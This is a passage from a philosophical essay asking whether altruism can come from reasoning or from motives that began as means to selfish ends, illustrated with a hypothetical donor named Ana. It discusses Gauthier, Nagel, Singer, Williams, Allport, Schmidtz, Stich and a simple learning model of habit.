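Whatever your neighbour does, you get 1 more by not helping. But if neither of you helps, you each get 1 instead of the 2 you would get if you both helped. Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always makes the choice that benefits her more. A constrained maximiser helps those she expects to help her, even though she would gain by not helping.

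If people could read each other's characters perfectly, constrained maximisers would help one another and get 2, while straightforward maximisers would get 1. Gauthier assumes that people can do this only fairly well. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, and p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a partner, helps, and gets nothing. With the numbers in the table, the average results are

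constrained: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward: 1 + 2rq

and the constrained maximiser does better when p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r. If half the population is constrained, she must be more than three times as likely to recognise a partner as to fall for a cheat. If nine-tenths are, a little over twice as likely is enough.

Gauthier assumed that these people take no interest in one another's interests, because he wanted to show that even they have reason to restrain themselves. His argument therefore explains Ana's donation poorly. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who can cooperate with her, and a two-year-old with malaria on another continent can do nothing for Ana.

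Constrained maximisers are not psychologically altruistic either, because they become cooperative only to do better for themselves. In *Reasons for Altruism*, Schmidtz (1993) asks how self-regarding people could pass up the larger payoff when they could take it, and suggests that they would have to develop the habit over time. This habit might eventually change what they want, but Gauthier's argument does not require it to.

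### Helping because it is right

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a man whose own troubles have left him with no sympathy for others. The man still helps people in need because he thinks it is his duty, and Kant says his help now has real moral worth for the first time.

Ana may be like this man. She wants to do what is right, believes that someone with her income ought to give, and so wants to give. A bank transfer is a means to funding a charity because it causes the charity to have more money. Giving is related to doing right a little differently, because if Ana's belief is true, giving is itself the right thing to do. But her desire to give still depends on that belief. If she became convinced that nobody has a duty to give, and she had no other motive, she would stop giving.

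A follower of Hume can accept all this, because Ana's reasoning has only shown her how to satisfy a desire she already had. Some rationalists deny that she needs that desire. On their view, as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains, someone who comes to believe that she is morally obliged to give Oxfam $200 may want to give it simply because she believes this. It would be hard to tell from the outside which account is true of someone. A woman with a lasting desire to do what is right, and a woman who acquires a new desire with each new moral belief, would both start giving after the same conversation. (Michael Smith thinks that good people are not like the first woman, because caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetish.)

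### Nagel's comparison with prudence

Nagel (1970), in *The possibility of altruism*, argues that altruism is a requirement of reason and does not depend on sympathy. His model is the way people look after their own futures. Suppose Ana learns that she will have a terrible toothache next month unless she sees a dentist now. Nothing hurts yet, but she has a reason to go. Nagel's argument runs roughly as follows:

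1. Whenever people act on purpose, we can say that they wanted to do what they did. But some desires, such as hunger, just come over us, while we have others because we see a reason for them. Nagel calls the latter "motivated" desires. A desire may accompany every action, but it does not follow that a desire is where every action starts.
2. Next month's pain gives Ana a reason to act now, whether or not she has any present desire about next month. When she sees this, she comes to want to go to the dentist, and this is a motivated desire.
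3. The reason applies now because Ana is the same person next month, and the present is only one time among others that are equally real. If she refused to count a pain because it was in the future, she would be failing to see that future as hers.
4. Ana is also only one person among others who are equally real. She can think about her own situation impersonally, as that of someone who has a toothache, without considering that the someone is her.
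5. When she judges that she has a reason to stop her own pain, she accepts a justification for wanting it to stop. If she really regards herself as one person among others, she must be able to make the same judgement impersonally, and it must still justify wanting the pain to stop. The reason must therefore be that someone is in pain, and whose pain it is can't matter.
6. So other people's pain gives Ana a reason to help them. When she sees this, she can come to want to help, just as she came to want to go to the dentist.

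Nagel connects this to a question people often ask each other: "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" If a man is standing on your foot, you resent it as well as dislike it, because you think your pain gives him a reason to move. If it does, then his pain would also give you a reason to act.

Nagel's argument that a desire need not come first is weaker than it looks. He is right that we can't refute him just by saying that everyone who acts wants something. But some motivated desires clearly do depend on other desires. For example, someone may want to go to the bar on Main Street because they want an espresso. Similarly, Ana may want to go to the dentist because she has always wanted not to suffer at any time in her life. Nagel has shown that the prudent person might not need such a desire, but he hasn't shown that she doesn't have one.

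The move from one person to everyone is also open to doubt. Ana could accept that each person has a reason to relieve their own pain. This principle is general and applies to her as one person among others, but it gives her no reason to relieve anyone else's pain. Nicholas Sturgeon raised an objection like this in 1974. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel gave up the claim that all reasons are impersonal, though he still thought that pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop.

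The obvious difference between the two cases is that Ana will have the toothache herself. Derek Parfit tried to use this difference against the egoist. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) recounts his argument that an egoist who says it makes no difference when a pain occurs has to explain why it makes a difference who feels it. Parfit later thought this argument had some force but was not decisive, which seems right. It is a problem for people who think the timing of a pain is obviously irrelevant, but they can answer that a person has a connection to her own future that she does not have to strangers.

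Nagel describes pure altruism as "the direct influence of one person's interest on the actions of another", and Schmid (2010) complains in *Philosophical Egoism* that Nagel gives no straightforward account of how this influence works. Schmid's own account starts with small favours, such as a woman moving along a park bench to make room for a stranger. She may have no desire for his comfort, but she is aware that he wants to sit down and acts on his desire much as she would act on her own. The intention to move has to be hers, but in Schmid's view the desire behind it does not. This account is fairly convincing for the park bench but less so for Ana's donation, because Ana has never met the children and can't be aware of what they want in the way the woman is aware of what the stranger wants.

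### Singer's expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer takes more account of biology. He argues that altruism began as an evolved drive to protect relatives and members of one's own group, and that reasoning then extended it. Singer is a utilitarian, so he thinks people ought to do whatever produces the best results for everyone affected.

The extension starts when people who live together have to defend their conduct to one another. Suppose a hunter wants the largest share of the meat. To persuade the others, he needs a reason that they could accept too, such as that whoever makes the kill should get more. Even if he says this only to get the meat, he has committed himself to a principle that will favour someone else on another day. Singer thinks that when people justify themselves to the whole group, they can't treat their own interests as more important than anyone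 else's just because they are their own.

People can then ask the same question about the group. If "because it's me" is not a good enough reason, it's hard to see why "because they're from my village" should be. According to Singer, the expansion can't justifiably stop until it covers everyone whose welfare our actions can affect, including animals that can suffer. He compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps onto it may go further than they meant to. One of his examples is Hobbes, who is said to have opened Euclid's geometry at a theorem he thought impossible and read backwards through the proofs until he had to accept it.

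This is plausible as a historical account. Singer writes, "[R]eason can master our genes." Reasoning probably spread because it was useful for finding food and winning disputes, but people can use an ability for purposes unrelated to why it evolved.

It is less clear that people who justify themselves have to become impartial. The hunter gives reasons to the others because they could refuse to share with him or drive him out. The families who need bed nets can't do anything like this to Ana. The practice of giving reasons could therefore have evolved to cover only the people whose cooperation matters. Singer would also consider "everyone should put their own village first" a bad principle, but it makes no exception for anybody, and every village could accept it.

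Singer tries to get around this in his best-known argument by starting from a case on which we already agree. If you walk past a pond where a small child is drowning, you ought to pull the child out, even if it ruins your clothes. Singer explains this by saying that we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so without giving up anything nearly as important. The same principle then requires people with money to spare to save children far away. Ana's friend may well have given her this argument. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, most people accept that they must save the drowning child but resist the conclusion about distant children. One explanation the article considers is that the principle is correct and people resist it out of self-interest. If so, many people have been given a decisive reason and are not moved by it.

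### Starting from what a person already wants

Bernard Williams offered a reason to expect this in his essay "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from motives she already has could lead her to do it. Wanting to do something does not always give her a reason to do it. A man who wants a gin and tonic may think he has a reason to drink from the bottle in front of him, but he has no such reason if it contains petrol.

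Williams counts much more than desires among a person's motives, including her loyalties, projects and emotional tendencies. He also thinks that deliberation can produce new desires, for example when someone vividly imagines what an outcome would be like. But deliberation has to start from motives the person already has. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If nothing he cares about could lead him to enlist, Williams thinks he has no reason to, however much his family want him to have one.

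Christine Korsgaard showed in 1986 that Nagel's argument satisfies Williams's condition if Nagel is right that anyone who can reason can be moved by other people's reasons. That capacity would then be among the motives from which everyone deliberates. The argument seems to fail the condition because it is supposed to work on people whatever they want.

The disagreement is about whether people have this capacity just because they can reason. A man might follow every step of Nagel's argument and still not care at all about other people's pain. Nagel has to call him irrational, like someone who knows he will have a toothache and does nothing about it. Williams would call him selfish or brutal, but would deny that he has made a mistake in reasoning. It's hard to see what the mistake would be, though this may only be because the argument for impersonal reasons is incomplete.

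Singer can accept that some people are like this. Sugimoto, in *Peter Singer and the "Why be Moral?" Problem*, argues that Singer does not intend to give everyone a reason to act morally. If so, Singer only needs to start his argument from a motive that most people have, and a desire to be consistent is an obvious candidate. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel uncomfortable when they notice that their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and that they try to reduce this discomfort.

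Suppose Ana notices that she would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child from a pond, but has never spent the price of the shoes on saving a child from malaria. She could become consistent by giving, by deciding that distance matters, or by deciding that she was never obliged to save the child in the pond. Wanting to be consistent gives her no reason to prefer any of these options. She rejects the last because she cares about the child in the pond. The desire to be consistent can therefore help extend her concern to more children, but only if she already cares about some of them.

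A further problem arises if she ultimately wants to be consistent. She would then be saving the children for the sake of her own consistency, which is not altruistic in the psychological sense. A defender of Singer should say that the discomfort only led her to think about the children who were further away, and that she now wants them to live whether or not this makes her more consistent.

A desire to be justified works better, because it already involves other people. T. M. Scanlon proposed in 1982 that moral motivation is a desire to be able to justify our actions to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. If Ana only wanted to be able to justify herself to her friend and her neighbours, she could give to whatever charity they approved of. For her desire to extend to the children, she must want to be able to justify herself to everyone her actions affect, including people who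 will never ask her to. But then she already has a fairly impartial motive, and less of her altruism would come from her friend's argument.

### Whether evolution counts against partiality

Singer later looked for a stronger basis for impartiality. Singer (2025), in his *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, recalls that he used to follow R. M. Hare, who thought moral judgements prescribe what everyone should do rather than report objective facts. While writing a book with the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he came to believe that ethics is objective.

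The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it rational for a person to do what is best for herself, and also rational for her to do what is best overall, counting her own good as no more important than anyone else's. He could find no rational way to choose when the two conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to solve this problem in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They argue that evolution gives us grounds for choosing what is best overall.

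De Lazari-Radek and Singer borrow part of an argument from Sharon Street. In 2006, Street pointed out that natural selection would have favoured some moral beliefs because of how they made our ancestors behave, whether or not the beliefs were true. If we believe something only because of a process like that, we should be less confident in it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think this applies to the belief that we should put ourselves or our families first, but not to universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally. People who valued strangers as much as their own children would usually have left fewer descendants. They suggest that we know this principle through reason, which evolved because it is generally useful and also lets us do advanced mathematics.

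In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) accepts this account of our ancestors for the sake of argument. He objects that universal benevolence requires Ana to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. She also has to believe that it is bad for children to suffer. But evolution explains the belief that pain is bad more easily than almost any other belief. Street had made this point herself, noting that an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would not have many descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit our partiality towards our families, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, which utilitarians need.

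Kahane considers several ways out, and argues that each of them also rescues partiality:

- They could deny that evolution explains our belief that pain is bad. But a tendency to put yourself first would not have helped your ancestors unless they also had some idea of what was good for them, such as avoiding injury. Selection would have had to favour both together.
- They could say that we can also see by reason that pain is bad. Many parents would say the same about their special duties to their children.
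- They could say that we are simply entitled to rely on a conviction as strong as this one. People have strong convictions about their families too.
- They could give up the idea that there are objective moral truths for evolution to have led us away from. Then they would have no argument against partiality, and universal benevolence would be harder to defend.

The most promising reply is that we know pain is bad because we feel it. This would not help the defender of partiality, because we can't tell from how pain feels that our own matters more than other people's. Kahane answers that we can know by introspection what pain is like, but that it is unclear what it would mean to observe in the same way that it is objectively bad. He adds, correctly, that this would be a different source of moral knowledge from the general power of reason that de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely on, but it's not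 obvious why they shouldn't use both.

Other critics doubt that evolution distinguishes between the two principles. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that rational benevolence is open to debunking as well. Roger Crisp objected that we should expect selection to have given us concern for ourselves and our relatives, which is neither egoism nor universal benevolence. In their 2016 reply, Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that egoism is not exactly what selection would produce. They point out that looking after your own interests usually helps you to reproduce, while sacrificing them to help strangers usually doesn't. They describe their argument as persuasive but not decisive.

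Crisp has since moved towards them for a different reason. Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings throw away something good for no reason. On the other, they sacrifice their own good for others and give it no special weight for being their own. Crisp now finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the beings on the first planet than of those on the second. He also thinks egoism depends on a common-sense idea of the self that may not survive reflection. But he still thinks that egoism resists the evolutionary argument at least as well as universal benevolence does, and that philosophers who disagree with equally capable colleagues should suspend judgement.

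Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, they have not shown that anyone acts on universal benevolence. They distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which require a desire, and their argument is about whether Ana's impartial judgement is justified. It does suggest that natural selection did not give her that judgement directly, which makes it harder to hold that her concern for distant children is simply an evolved impulse. But as Kahane's objection suggests, her belief that a fever is bad for a child may have an evolutionary explanation even if her belief that every child counts equally does not, so her value could be partly evolved and partly reasoned.

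### If an argument gave Ana her aim

On the strongest version of the view, Ana did not need to care about distant children before she talked to her friend. She came to want to prevent their deaths because she accepted that those deaths were as bad as the death of a child in front of her. This explains why she moved her donations when she learned that the vitamin charity would save more children, since the argument she had accepted was about children's deaths and not malaria in particular.

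It also predicts that if she found a mistake in the argument, her desire to save the children would weaken, unless something else had come to support it. If her friend's argument only directed a concern she already had, she should still want the children to be well, even if she no longer thought she had to pay for it.

Suppose next that a new vaccine wipes out malaria without any help from Ana. She should be delighted if she wanted the children to live, but if all she wanted was to do her duty, she has one duty fewer and no particular reason to be pleased. A person who gives out of duty would therefore react differently to this news from a person who gives out of a reasoned concern for others, even though the two may have made identical payments for years.

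It is harder to say what would show that she had no relevant desire beforehand. Researchers could measure how much people care about strangers and about being moral, then give them an argument for donating. If the argument changed the behaviour only of those who already cared a good deal, this would count heavily against the claim that reasoning needs no prior desire. If it also changed the behaviour of people who had seemed not to care, a follower of Hume could say that the researchers had missed a desire. The experiment would be a fair test only if he said in advance what would convince him that these people had no such desire.

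Nagel's defenders can similarly say that anyone who understands the argument and isn't moved by it is irrational, so no number of unmoved people would refute the claim that reason *requires* altruism. But if hardly anyone ever acquired a new concern for others by reasoning, it would be hard to believe that Ana had.

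## The view that altruism adopted as a means can become an end

Ana could also have come to care about distant children without accepting any moral argument. Suppose she started giving only to win the respect of a friend who respects people who give. Funding the charity was then a subgoal of winning that respect. Five years later, she and the friend have lost touch. Ana still gives, and she is upset when she reads that malaria deaths have risen, although nobody would think less of her if she weren't.

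On one view, Ana may now want the children to be well for their own sake, even though her reasons were selfish at first. Someone who holds this view must explain how a desire can persist after losing its original purpose, and why it should last longer than a leftover habit would. They need not claim that she cared about the children all along or that reasoning gave her the concern.

### Gay, Hartley and Mill

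The English clergyman John Gay proposed in a 1731 essay that we first love things because we see that they promote our happiness. We then "annex pleasure" to them, until we can't think of the thing without thinking of the pleasure. Lustila (2017), in *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, explains how Gay applied this to benevolence. We depend on other people for our happiness, so we come to associate their happiness with ours, and this association gives us benevolent motives.

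Gay thought that these acquired motives feel like instincts to the people who have them, and that this had misled philosophers such as Francis Hutcheson, who believed that people have a moral sense. If Gay was right, Ana can't tell by introspection whether her concern for children is inborn. Gay did not consider the process itself moral, and also used it to explain envy.

The physician David Hartley built a general theory of the mind on Gay's idea in *Observations on Man* (1749). John Stuart Mill later used the idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861) to answer critics who said that happiness can't be the only ultimate good, because virtue is good in itself. His reply, as summarised in a LitCharts study guide, compares virtue with money. People at first want money for what it will buy, but they want those things so much that they begin to want money itself, and having it becomes a large part of their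 idea of a happy life. Mill thought virtue could become part of a person's happiness in the same way.

The miser shows how someone can lose sight of what a means was for, but it is not clear what Mill meant by calling virtue a part of happiness. If Ana wants children to live because she thinks it will make her happier, her goal is still her own happiness. Mill could instead have meant that a happy life consists partly of getting things we want for their own sake. Ana would then have to care about the children first, and their recovery would make her happier because she cared. This reading is better for explaining altruism, but it is hard to reconcile with Mill's claim that happiness is the only thing we desire as an end.

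### Allport on motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but do not go on depending on them, just as a tree does not go on feeding on its seed. He called this independence functional autonomy. His account does not treat happiness as the common source of motives. He also objected to theories that traced every adult motive to a few instincts. William McDougall, for example, held that an enthusiastic collector of bric-a-brac, a kindly old philanthropist and a mother are all driven by the parental instinct.

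Most of his examples come from ordinary life. A sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. The example closest to altruism is that of a young mother who does not want her baby. She looks after it because she fears the law and what the neighbours will say, and perhaps because she hopes the child will support her in old age. She comes to love the child through looking after it. Years later the child is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him.

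The story is persuasive as a description of an unselfish motive replacing a selfish one, but less persuasive as evidence that the selfish motive *turned into* the unselfish one. If natural selection gave parents a disposition to love the children they spend time with, fear of the neighbours only kept the mother near her baby long enough for that love to develop. A defender of evolved concern could therefore accept everything in the story. Ana's case is harder to explain this way, because she has never held or fed any of the children her money helps.

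Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it after eating their fill, and people who had to break off a task tended to go back to it, even if it was trivial. He added, without giving a source, that factory workers whose pay incentives had ended kept working at the faster pace. These examples suggest that behaviour can outlast the reason for it. They don't show that the rats or the workers wanted anything for its own sake, because an animal can keep doing something without having a goal.

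McDougall had already raised a good objection to ideas of this kind. If a means can become a motive through use, then the skills we use most should motivate us most. Adults have walked and dressed thousands of times, yet they seldom do either for its own sake. Allport replied that only skills a person has not yet mastered can become motives. A child who is learning to dress does so for fun and loses interest once it is easy. A scientist's curiosity lasts because she never runs out of problems.

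This reply fits Ana quite well. She is not fond of bank transfers, which she mastered long ago, but preventing disease is a task nobody has finished. However, Allport's account implies that she should prefer tasks that stay unfinished. If she has become attached to fighting malaria, a vaccine that wiped it out might leave her a little lost.

### Choosing an end and pursuing it

Gay and Allport described changes that happen to people. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, asks whether a person can have good reason to give herself a new final end. Many economists and philosophers assume she can't. They think we justify a means by showing that it serves an end, so nothing justifies a final end, which serves no further end.

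Schmidtz begins with three familiar kinds of end, and illustrates them with a two-mile run:

- If he wants to run just for the sake of being out running, the run is a final end.
- If he wants to run because he wants to be healthy, the run is an instrumental end.
- If he wants to run because he wants some aerobic exercise, the run is a constitutive end. It doesn't cause him to get exercise at some later time, because running is itself a way of exercising.

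One run can belong to more than one kind, since he may enjoy running and also want to be healthy.

Schmidtz then adds a fourth kind, the maieutic end, which a person achieves by coming to have other ends. As a teenager, Kate did not know what she wanted to do with her life, but she wanted something to aim at, and in particular a career. She decided to become a surgeon, went to medical school, and now pursues surgery as an end in itself. Settling on a career was her maieutic end, and she achieved it by making surgery a final end. The word "maieutic" comes from the Greek for midwifery, which people use to describe how Socrates taught.

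Schmidtz argues that choosing an end is different from pursuing it, and that a person can do the two for different reasons. Kate chose surgery because she wanted a career, but it does not follow that she operates on patients in order to have one. This is his reply to the objection that surgery must be an instrumental end for Kate if she chose it as a way of settling on a career.

An objector could insist that our reason for pursuing something must match our reason for choosing it. When we choose something as a means, we pursue it for whatever we chose it for. When we choose something as a final end, we both choose and pursue it because we think it good in itself. Schmidtz replies that nothing in the definitions guarantees this match. He may have encouraged his own love of writing because he knew that universities hire people who love to write. If his reason for writing had to stay the same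 as his reason for developing that love, he would have no chance of still wanting to write after he retired, which is hardly plausible. Whether people's reasons change in this way is a question for psychology.

A more stubborn critic says that Kate's wish for a career never goes away and still drives her work. Schmidtz agrees that this is true of some people, who choose a career and then pursue it only for money or to keep busy. But he distinguishes what someone values from what she is trying to get. He values his car all the time, but he would chase it only if the parking brake failed and it rolled downhill. Similarly, Kate can go on valuing having a career without trying to get one, because she already has one. She would have to try again only if she gave up surgery.

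This is how a maieutic end differs from the end that an ordinary means serves. Suppose Kate had become a surgeon only for prestige. If she stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to go on. Her teenage wish to settle on a career also disappears, but because she has fulfilled it, and surgery does not become pointless.

Schmidtz's distinction shows that someone can choose a final end for the sake of something else without contradicting herself, but he offers no data on how often this happens. He does not think that an act of will is usually enough. For example, people who want someone to love achieve this maieutic end gradually, as they spend time with a particular person and get used to making that person happy.

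Schmidtz also tries to justify the maieutic ends themselves. Choosing a career, a spouse or an ideal is a way of finding something to live for. In the simplest version of his model, we take the wish to have something to live for as given. In a second version, we explain this wish by its contribution to survival, since people with things to live for have a stronger will to survive. In a third, we also justify survival by the final ends that a person can pursue only by staying alive. The justification is then circular, because final ends give people something to live for, which helps them survive, which lets them pursue their final ends. Schmidtz thinks the circle is harmless because each step is a factual claim about how people work.

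Even if this is right, it justifies only having some final end or other. Someone could find something to live for in building model railways, so the view still needs a further argument for why she should care about other people.

### Reasons to start caring about others

Schmidtz gives such an argument in *Reasons for Altruism*. He thinks a person who set aside her concern for others, and considered only her own interests, would have reason to want that concern. If she cares only about herself, she has little to live for, and over time this can weaken even her concern for herself. Caring about others exposes her to more disappointments but makes deeper satisfactions possible. Also, much of what people want from life comes to them because they matter to others, and it's hard to matter to others without paying attention to their interests.

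Unusually, this plan works only if Ana really comes to care. Schmidtz writes that unless the new concerns become ends in themselves, "we fail to achieve our purpose in cultivating them". If Ana wanted a friend's respect, she could get it by giving money and pretending convincingly to care, but pretending could not give her something to live for.

Schmidtz says that if Ana starts to care about others because caring is good for her, her later help isn't selfish. A person can have one reason for wanting to be moved by another, as when someone worried about her health tries to develop a taste for vegetables. Whether Ana's help is altruistic depends on the reason that moves her when she helps.

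Ana can't just decide to have the taste or the concern, though. Schmidtz says that we can't control our characters directly, but our actions shape them through habit. Each time Ana helps someone, she makes it a little easier to be a person who helps. He thinks we tend to neglect this because natural selection made us worry about physical injury, and slow damage to our characters isn't painful.

Schmidtz's argument applies only to some people. Someone who is struggling to survive does not need new concerns, and Schmidtz allows that she may be unable to take them on. He also holds that it would be irrational for people who start from self-interest to develop concerns that regularly lead them to sacrifice themselves, though they may still end up making a great sacrifice. A soldier who comes to care deeply about his comrades accepts a small risk that he will one day want to die for them. If that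 day comes, he will already care about them, even though an onlooker who has not formed such a bond may decide that it is not worth forming.

Schmidtz's argument supports concern for friends and neighbours better than concern for children overseas. Ana would matter to the people around her if she coached a local football team, but the children don't know she exists. Helping them could give her something to live for, but so could many other causes, and the argument gives her no particular reason to choose the one that helps most.

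### What learning can preserve

Habit can mean many things, and a simple model of learning makes the idea more precise. Suppose that Ana's mind stores a value V for donating, and that V affects how strongly she is inclined to donate again. It starts at zero. After each donation her friend praises her, and the praise counts as a reward r of 1. Her mind then moves the stored value a fifth of the way towards the reward she got:

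V ← V + 0.2(r − V)

The first donation raises V from 0 to 0.2. The second raises it by a fifth of the remaining 0.8, to 0.36. After n donations V is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so after ten it is about 0.89.

Suppose the friend loses interest and tells Ana so. If Ana decides by working out what each action will lead to, the value of donating drops to zero as soon as she hears this, because she wanted praise and donating will no longer bring any. The news doesn't change the stored value, which summarises past rewards without recording what they were. That value falls only when she donates and receives no praise, by a fifth each time.

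| | Value from planning ahead | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| After ten praised donations | 1 | 0.89 |
| On learning that praise will stop | 0 | 0.89 |
| After one donation without praise | 0 | 0.71 |
| After three | 0 | 0.46 |
| After five | 0 | 0.29 |
| After ten | 0 | 0.10 |

The stored value therefore outlasts its purpose, but it fades unless something else sustains it. Allport knew of this problem and noted that a dog stops salivating at the sound of a bell if food never follows it. He also pointed out that one terrifying experience can leave a person with a lifelong phobia. The model cannot produce this effect, though the praise Ana received from her friend was presumably less memorable than such an experience.

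There is some evidence for the two kinds of value. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing much as before, as if they no longer took the outcome into account. Habits like this have proved difficult to create in people, and Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts in 2018.

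An experiment on cooperation is closer to Ana's situation. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had some people play repeated games in which they earned more by cooperating, and others play repeated games in which they didn't. Everyone then played games with no future rounds, where being selfish earned more. Those who had come from the cooperative setting were more generous, particularly if they tended to rely on intuition. The effect appeared within a single session, so it is weak evidence about the next five years.

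What the stored value is attached to matters as much as how long it lasts. In the model, it is attached to donating. If that is all Ana has learned, she is inclined to make payments, but that is not a desire for anyone's well-being. She would be just as inclined to pay after learning that the nets were rotting in a warehouse. But if her friend always praised her while they were talking about children who had recovered, the value might attach to the thought of a child getting well, much as Gay supposed. Ana would then want children to get well.

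The model also complicates the rough test of whether a desire goes away with the belief that supported it. If Ana's interest in the children vanishes on the day her friend tells her that the praise will stop, it was a subgoal. If it fades over the following year, it had needed praise to last, but it had not depended on a belief that the children's recovery would bring her praise. It was therefore already an ultimate desire under the definition based on what sustains a desire now.

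### What might keep the concern alive

The support could come from a new reward. Suppose that when the praise stops, each donation still gives Ana a feeling of satisfaction, which counts as an r of 0.5. The stored value then falls to about 0.63 after five donations and eventually settles at 0.5 instead of zero. As with Barry and his father, this feeling could sustain her concern without being what she wants. Psychologists have proposed several more specific ways a motive that began outside a person can become secure.

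Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory describes internalisation. At first Ana gives because her friend will criticise her if she doesn't. Later she gives because she would feel guilty if she stopped. Later still she gives because she thinks preventing malaria is important, and eventually that belief fits with her other values. Deci and colleagues tested part of the theory in *Facilitating Internalization* (1994) by asking students to do a dull task on a computer. They varied whether students heard a good reason for the task, whether the experimenter admitted that it was boring, and whether the instructions made it sound like a choice. Students who had at least two of these advantages were more likely to carry on when they were free to stop, and those who carried on longer also tended to say that they valued the task.

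This is evidence that how people are asked affects whether they adopt an aim as their own, but doing a dull task for a few minutes is very different from making a moral commitment. The theory's use of "extrinsic" can also be misleading, because Deci and Ryan apply the word even to a fully internalised motive if the person acts for a result beyond the activity itself. If Ana gave purely so that children would live, her giving would be extrinsic in this sense and also altruistic.

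Arie Kruglanski and colleagues proposed in 2018 that an activity comes to seem worth doing for its own sake when people can no longer easily separate it from its goal. They call this the fusion of means and ends. It should be stronger when the activity and the goal have often occurred together, when the activity serves no other goal, and when the reward comes quickly. In *It's About Time* (2018), Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach found that people who received a bonus for a task sooner were more interested in the task for its own sake than people who received it later. The size of the bonus did not explain the difference.

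Fusion could explain why Ana enjoys giving, but her enjoyment might depend on the goal of her friend's respect, so giving might lose its appeal once the friend had gone. A more serious problem is that someone can enjoy giving for its own sake without caring whether it does any good. The theory would explain altruism better if the children's recovery, rather than the act of giving, fused with the friend's respect.

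A third possibility is that Ana has come to think of herself as a caring person. In 2002, Karl Aquino and Americus Reed introduced a widely used measure of moral identity, meaning how important it is to someone to be caring, fair, honest and so on. Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies in 2016 and found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. The square of that correlation is about 0.05, so differences in moral identity account for about 5% of the differences in behaviour. Even this may overstate its influence, since people who help a lot may conclude from their own behaviour that they are caring.

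Ana's identity as a caring person could plausibly outlast a friendship, because she takes it with her wherever she goes. But it may give her the wrong ultimate desire. If she ultimately wants to *be* a caring person, then helping the children is a means to that, or perhaps a constitutive end, and she would be disappointed to learn that someone else had already paid for all the nets.

### Norms that people come to follow for their own sake

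The last candidate is social norms. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, imagines a girl, Emma, who obeys her community's moral norms because she believes God will punish her if she doesn't. As an adult she loses that belief but still wants to obey some of the norms. He also imagines Tom, who runs every day in the hope of making the Olympic team. Tom realises he'll never be fast enough but still wants to run, even though he no longer thinks it will get him anything.

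Stich thinks that cases like these must be common. They would never happen only if our minds tracked the beliefs behind every instrumental desire and deleted the desire whenever one of those beliefs changed, which seems unlikely. A hedonist would answer that Tom must now be running for pleasure. Stich sets this aside because he is assuming for the sake of argument that psychological altruism exists, in which case hedonism is false. But even if hedonism is false as a general theory, Tom could still run because he expects to enjoy it, so the example must also assume that he doesn't.

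More ambitiously, Stich tries to explain why people might have a mechanism that turns norms into ultimate desires. He takes his explanation from the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who argued in 2007 that norms help people coordinate. Different sets of norms may work equally well, but a person who ignores the local ones will do badly. Natural selection may therefore have produced a mechanism that identifies the norms around us and makes us want to follow them for their own sake. Emma's fear of God may have come first, but the mechanism could work without that fear.

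If only some communities have norms that require helping, ultimate desires to help could be common there and rare elsewhere. Stich points out that the volunteers in Batson's experiments were all American and nearly all students. Even if those experiments prove that the volunteers were altruists, they leave open whether altruism is part of human psychology everywhere.

In *Ontogeny of Prosocial Behavior Across Diverse Societies* (2013), Bailey House and colleagues gave 326 children and 120 adults in six societies, including foragers, herders and city-dwellers, a chance to benefit someone else. When this meant giving something up, children in all six societies became less generous as they approached middle childhood. After that the societies diverged, and the children became more like the adults around them. When they didn't have to give anything up, children in every society became more generous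 with age, and the societies differed little. We would expect this pattern if local norms shape people's willingness to give something up for others. It doesn't show whether the older children wanted to help for its own sake or helped because they had learned what would happen if they didn't.

Stich's argument has a gap even if Sripada is right. Stich says that someone who acts on an ultimate desire to help, acquired from a norm, is psychologically altruistic. But Emma's desire is to *obey the norm*. If she visits a sick neighbour because visiting the sick is what one does, she may not care whether the neighbour feels any better. She then resembles Kant's man who helps only out of duty. To produce altruism, the mechanism would have to turn a norm such as "visit the sick" into a desire for what the norm is meant to achieve. It might do so, but coordination requires only that she visit.

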